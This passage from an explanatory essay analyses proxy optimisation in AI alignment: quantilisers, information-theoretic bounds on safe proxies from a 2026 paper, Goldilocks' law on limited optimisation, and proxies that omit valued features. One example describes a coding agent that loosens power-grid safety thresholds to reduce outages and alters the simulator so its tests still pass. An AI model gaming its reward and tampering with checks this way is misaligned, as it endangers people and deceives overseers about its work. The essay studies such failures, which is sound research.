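For example, suppose true utility is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Nine in ten proxy scores have an error with standard deviation 1, and the others have an error with standard deviation 10. The agent knows this but can't tell which scores have the larger error.

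| Proxy score | Average true utility, given the score |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.96 |
| 3.3 | 1.35 |
| 4 | 1.14 |
| 6 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 0.20 |

A score of 6 almost certainly contains a large error, so it is weak evidence of high true utility. The agent therefore prefers an action that scores 3.3 to one that scores 6 or 20. An agent that wrongly believed every error had a standard deviation of 1 would choose the action that scores 20, expecting a true utility of 10 but getting 0.20 on average.

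A wrong belief can do much more harm in the running example. An agent that knew the top plan was faulty would choose the second-best plan and get a true utility of 99.9, which no quantiliser can match. An agent might instead believe that each plan has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being faulty, whatever its score. This belief gives the correct overall fault rate, but it leads the agent to choose the top plan, which has a true utility of −900 rather than the 99 the agent expects.

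An agent could represent doubts about its prior with a second prior over possible priors. But then it would maximise an objective that depends on the second prior, and mistakes in that prior would have the same effect as mistakes in the first.

The best quantiliser in the running example has an average true utility of 86. This is about 14 points lower than correct beliefs would give, but the limit avoids most of a possible loss of 1,000. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much the designer trusts the agent's prior.

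### Measuring the proxy's reliability in bits

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer must tell an agent before unlimited optimisation becomes safe. They imagine an agent that knows its environment perfectly and maximises U. Both U and V are consequentialist objectives in their sense, meaning they depend only on outcomes and not on how the agent reaches them.

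The mutual information between true and proxy utility, I(V; U), measures the proxy's reliability. If the designer sends all the information about V in a fixed-length message, that message must be at least I(V; U) bits long. A yes-or-no comparison between two outcomes chosen without knowledge of V can add at most one bit.

The paper's example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes. A designer could add a rule against either trick, but there may be too many possible tricks to list in advance.

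Three quantities determine how much information is necessary:

- The *contemporary value* is the highest average true utility of any policy chosen without information about the environment or about V. A robot controlled by an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, doing little good or harm.
- The *primordial value* is the average true utility when a fully capable agent maximises a reward unrelated to V. Such an agent might rearrange the world in pursuit of an arbitrary goal.
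- The *attainability* of an outcome is the highest probability with which an agent that knows the environment could bring it about, averaged over possible environments.

True utility lies between −1 and 1, and the primordial value is assumed to be at least 0. Let b be the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of true utility under that arbitrary goal. The designer picks a safety threshold t between b and the contemporary value, and an average true utility below t counts as catastrophic. Because t is set relative to these two values, a catastrophe here could be much milder than the word suggests.

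If α is the attainability of the most attainable outcome, Theorem 1 states that an agent can reach the threshold only if

I(V; U) ≥ (1/α) × [t log₂(t/b) + (1 − t) log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b))]

The expression in square brackets is the KL divergence between two coins that land heads with probabilities t and b. The theorem assumes that the true utilities of outcomes are independent and drawn from the same distribution, and that knowing which outcome distributions an agent can achieve reveals nothing about V.

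### Why the bits multiply

Marklund and colleagues explain the theorem with a simple case. Every outcome is either safe, with a true utility of 1, or unsafe, with a true utility of 0. Each outcome is safe with probability 0.01, say, independently of the others. Each is attainable with probability α. A policy leads to one outcome with certainty.

The derivation takes four steps:

1. Let L = 1/α and give every outcome a random label from 1 to L. Draw one label at random, and let only the outcomes with that label be attainable. Each outcome is then attainable with probability α, as before.
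2. The agent chooses the attainable outcome with the highest proxy score. The designer doesn't know which label will be drawn, so the highest-scoring outcome has to be safe in enough of the L groups.
3. Without any information about V, the highest-scoring outcome in a group is safe with probability 0.01. Raising this to t takes at least as many bits about that group as the KL divergence in the theorem, with b = 0.01. For t = 0.5, that is 2.33 bits.
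4. Information about one group reveals nothing about another, so the bits add up. Concentrating them on a few groups doesn't help, because the divergence is convex in t. The total is therefore at least L × 2.33 bits.

With 1,000 groups, the designer needs at least 2,330 bits. In effect, the designer has to supply a contingency plan, because any particular safe outcome will probably be unattainable.

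In this simple case, a policy chosen blindly can be safe nine times in ten, even though only one attainable outcome in a hundred is safe. Marklund and colleagues get this result by matching safe policies with safe outcomes in two infinite lists. If the lists were finite and every policy led to a different outcome, the two shares would be equal. With finite lists, the shares can differ in this way only if many policies lead to the same few safe outcomes, as when nearly every untrained robot ends up on the floor.

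The running example has no such gap. An agent with an arbitrary goal would choose the faulty plan about once in 1,024 cases, the same as an agent choosing at random, so there is no threshold to which the theorem applies. The theorem's force depends on the claim that most outcomes a capable agent pursues for unrelated reasons are bad for people.

### Testing the claim that the cost is prohibitive

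Marklund and colleagues conclude that a safe proxy needs a prohibitive amount of information. The table shows the minimum for t = 0.5 and b = 0.01.

| Attainability | Minimum information | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,300 bits | 290 bytes |
| 1 in a million | 2.3 million bits | 290 kilobytes |
| 1 in a billion | 2.3 billion bits | 290 megabytes |
| 1 in a trillion | 2.3 trillion bits | 290 gigabytes |

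An attainability of one in a million therefore requires less information than a short novel contains. It would still take at least 2.3 million comparisons, while Gao and colleagues' study used 100,000. Almost nobody could collect enough comparisons for an attainability of one in a billion.

Lowering b has much less effect, because only its logarithm enters the formula. Reducing b from one in a hundred to one in a million raises the number of bits per group from 2.3 to 9.

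Marklund and colleagues reach far larger figures by supposing that describing one outcome of the coding agent's work might take terabytes, and that the contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. However, the length of an outcome's description doesn't appear in the theorem. For the expression in square brackets to reach one terabyte at t = 0.5, b would have to be about 1 in 2 to the power of 16 trillion. Marklund and colleagues give no argument for a value that small.

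A language model trained on terabytes of human writing may also have a lot of information about what people want before anyone labels a comparison. This doesn't refute the theorem, which only gives a minimum, and meeting that minimum doesn't guarantee safety. The theorem also assumes that U contains no information about the environment beyond what V implies, whereas human writing describes how the world works.

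The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that outcomes are independent, so that learning about one reveals nothing about any other. But a person who objects to one blackout will probably object to a similar one an hour later. Theorem 2 therefore sorts outcomes into known groups. True utility is the same throughout a group and independent between groups, and α becomes the attainability of the most attainable group.

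Marklund and colleagues argue that this helps little, but they assume that either all the outcomes in a group are attainable or none are. Suppose instead that a group contains a million outcomes, each independently attainable with probability one in a million. At least one is then attainable 63 per cent of the time, and the minimum falls from 2.3 million bits to 3.7 bits. Real cases probably lie between these extremes, so the theorem shows only that specifying a safe proxy could take very many bits.

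### Goldilocks' law

The same paper contains a more hopeful result about agents with limited capabilities. Let π₀ choose evenly among the best uninformed policies, and let the agent maximise its proxy score minus a KL penalty for departing from π₀. Suppose also that the sets of policies and outcomes are finite, and that some of the uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. Then, by Theorem 3, for any positive number of bits K, there is a proxy with I(V; U) ≤ K and a strength of optimisation λ for which average true utility exceeds the contemporary value. Marklund and colleagues call this Goldilocks' law.

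To prove it, they use the proxy

U = ηV + noise

where η is a small positive number and the noise is normal and independent of V. Making η smaller reduces the information in the proxy as far as one likes. By the exponential rule, a slight increase in λ from zero raises each policy's probability in proportion to how far its proxy score exceeds the average. The noise cancels out on average, so true utility initially rises at a rate of

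η × average variance of the policies' true utilities under π₀

This is positive whenever the policies differ, so some small λ must improve on π₀.

The improvement can be slight. Suppose 900 of 1,000 policies lead to the same harmless outcome, with a true utility of 1, and the other 100 lead to 100 different bad outcomes, each with a true utility of 0. The agent knows which outcome each policy leads to, but the designer doesn't. Each outcome's proxy score is its true utility plus normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1.

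| Strength of optimisation, λ | Chance of the harmless outcome |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 92% |
| 1 | 91% |
| 2 | about 80% |
| No limit | 8% |

The best setting gains about 2 percentage points, and removing the limit loses 82. The unlimited agent compares 101 outcomes, and one of the 100 bad ones usually scores highest. A KL penalty gives the harmless outcome an advantage because 900 policies lead to it.

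Theorem 3 supports limiting optimisation in principle, but it doesn't give the best λ or the size of the gain. It also shows only that a suitable proxy exists, not that any particular proxy has a useful setting. With Wahi's proxy B, which overrated the most common output, true reward started falling with the first extra draw.

### Proxies that omit something people value

A count of bits doesn't distinguish between a proxy that is slightly wrong about everything and one that leaves out something important. The philosopher Sven Neth studies the second kind in *Against Proxy Optimization*, building on a 2020 model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell. In the model, the world has several valuable features, and having more of one eventually means having less of another. If an optimiser converges on the highest possible proxy score, every feature missing from the proxy falls to its lowest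 possible level, because otherwise the optimiser could still raise the score by taking resources from a missing feature.

In Neth's example, the features are happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is x + y, neither feature can be negative, and limited resources impose the constraint 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The highest achievable utility is 6.64, with equal amounts of each feature. An optimiser that maximises only happiness ends with 4.25 units of it and no beauty. True utility therefore falls if the world started with 3 units of each, but rises slightly if it started with 2 of each.

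Neth therefore adds a condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some missing feature is currently above its minimum and any world with that feature at its minimum would be worse than the present one. Under this condition, maximising the proxy must eventually make things worse than they were at the start. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell used a different condition, which excludes any utility function with a lowest possible value.

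The model has no measure of information, but it is relevant to Marklund and colleagues' argument. A designer could use millions of bits to describe the value of happiness and still get a world without beauty. Adding beauty to the proxy might prevent this with very few bits. The number of bits a designer supplies is therefore a poor guide to the proxy's safety unless those bits cover the features that optimisation would sacrifice.

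Neth also discusses "chill optimisation", which means optimising a proxy until true utility starts to fall, then stopping and looking for a better proxy. This doesn't require estimating the proxy's reliability in advance, but somebody has to notice when true utility falls. Neth warns that the effects may take time to appear, and that true utility may fall for unrelated reasons.

Rare harms make the fall particularly hard to notice. In the running example with evenly spaced scores, raising a quantiliser's budget from 3 bits to 4 lowers average true utility from 86 to 81. But the faulty plan appears only once in 64 choices, so a designer who watched 20 choices at the higher budget would have a 73 per cent chance of never seeing it. If it didn't appear, those choices would average about 97 in true utility, and the designer would probably conclude that the larger budget was an improvement.
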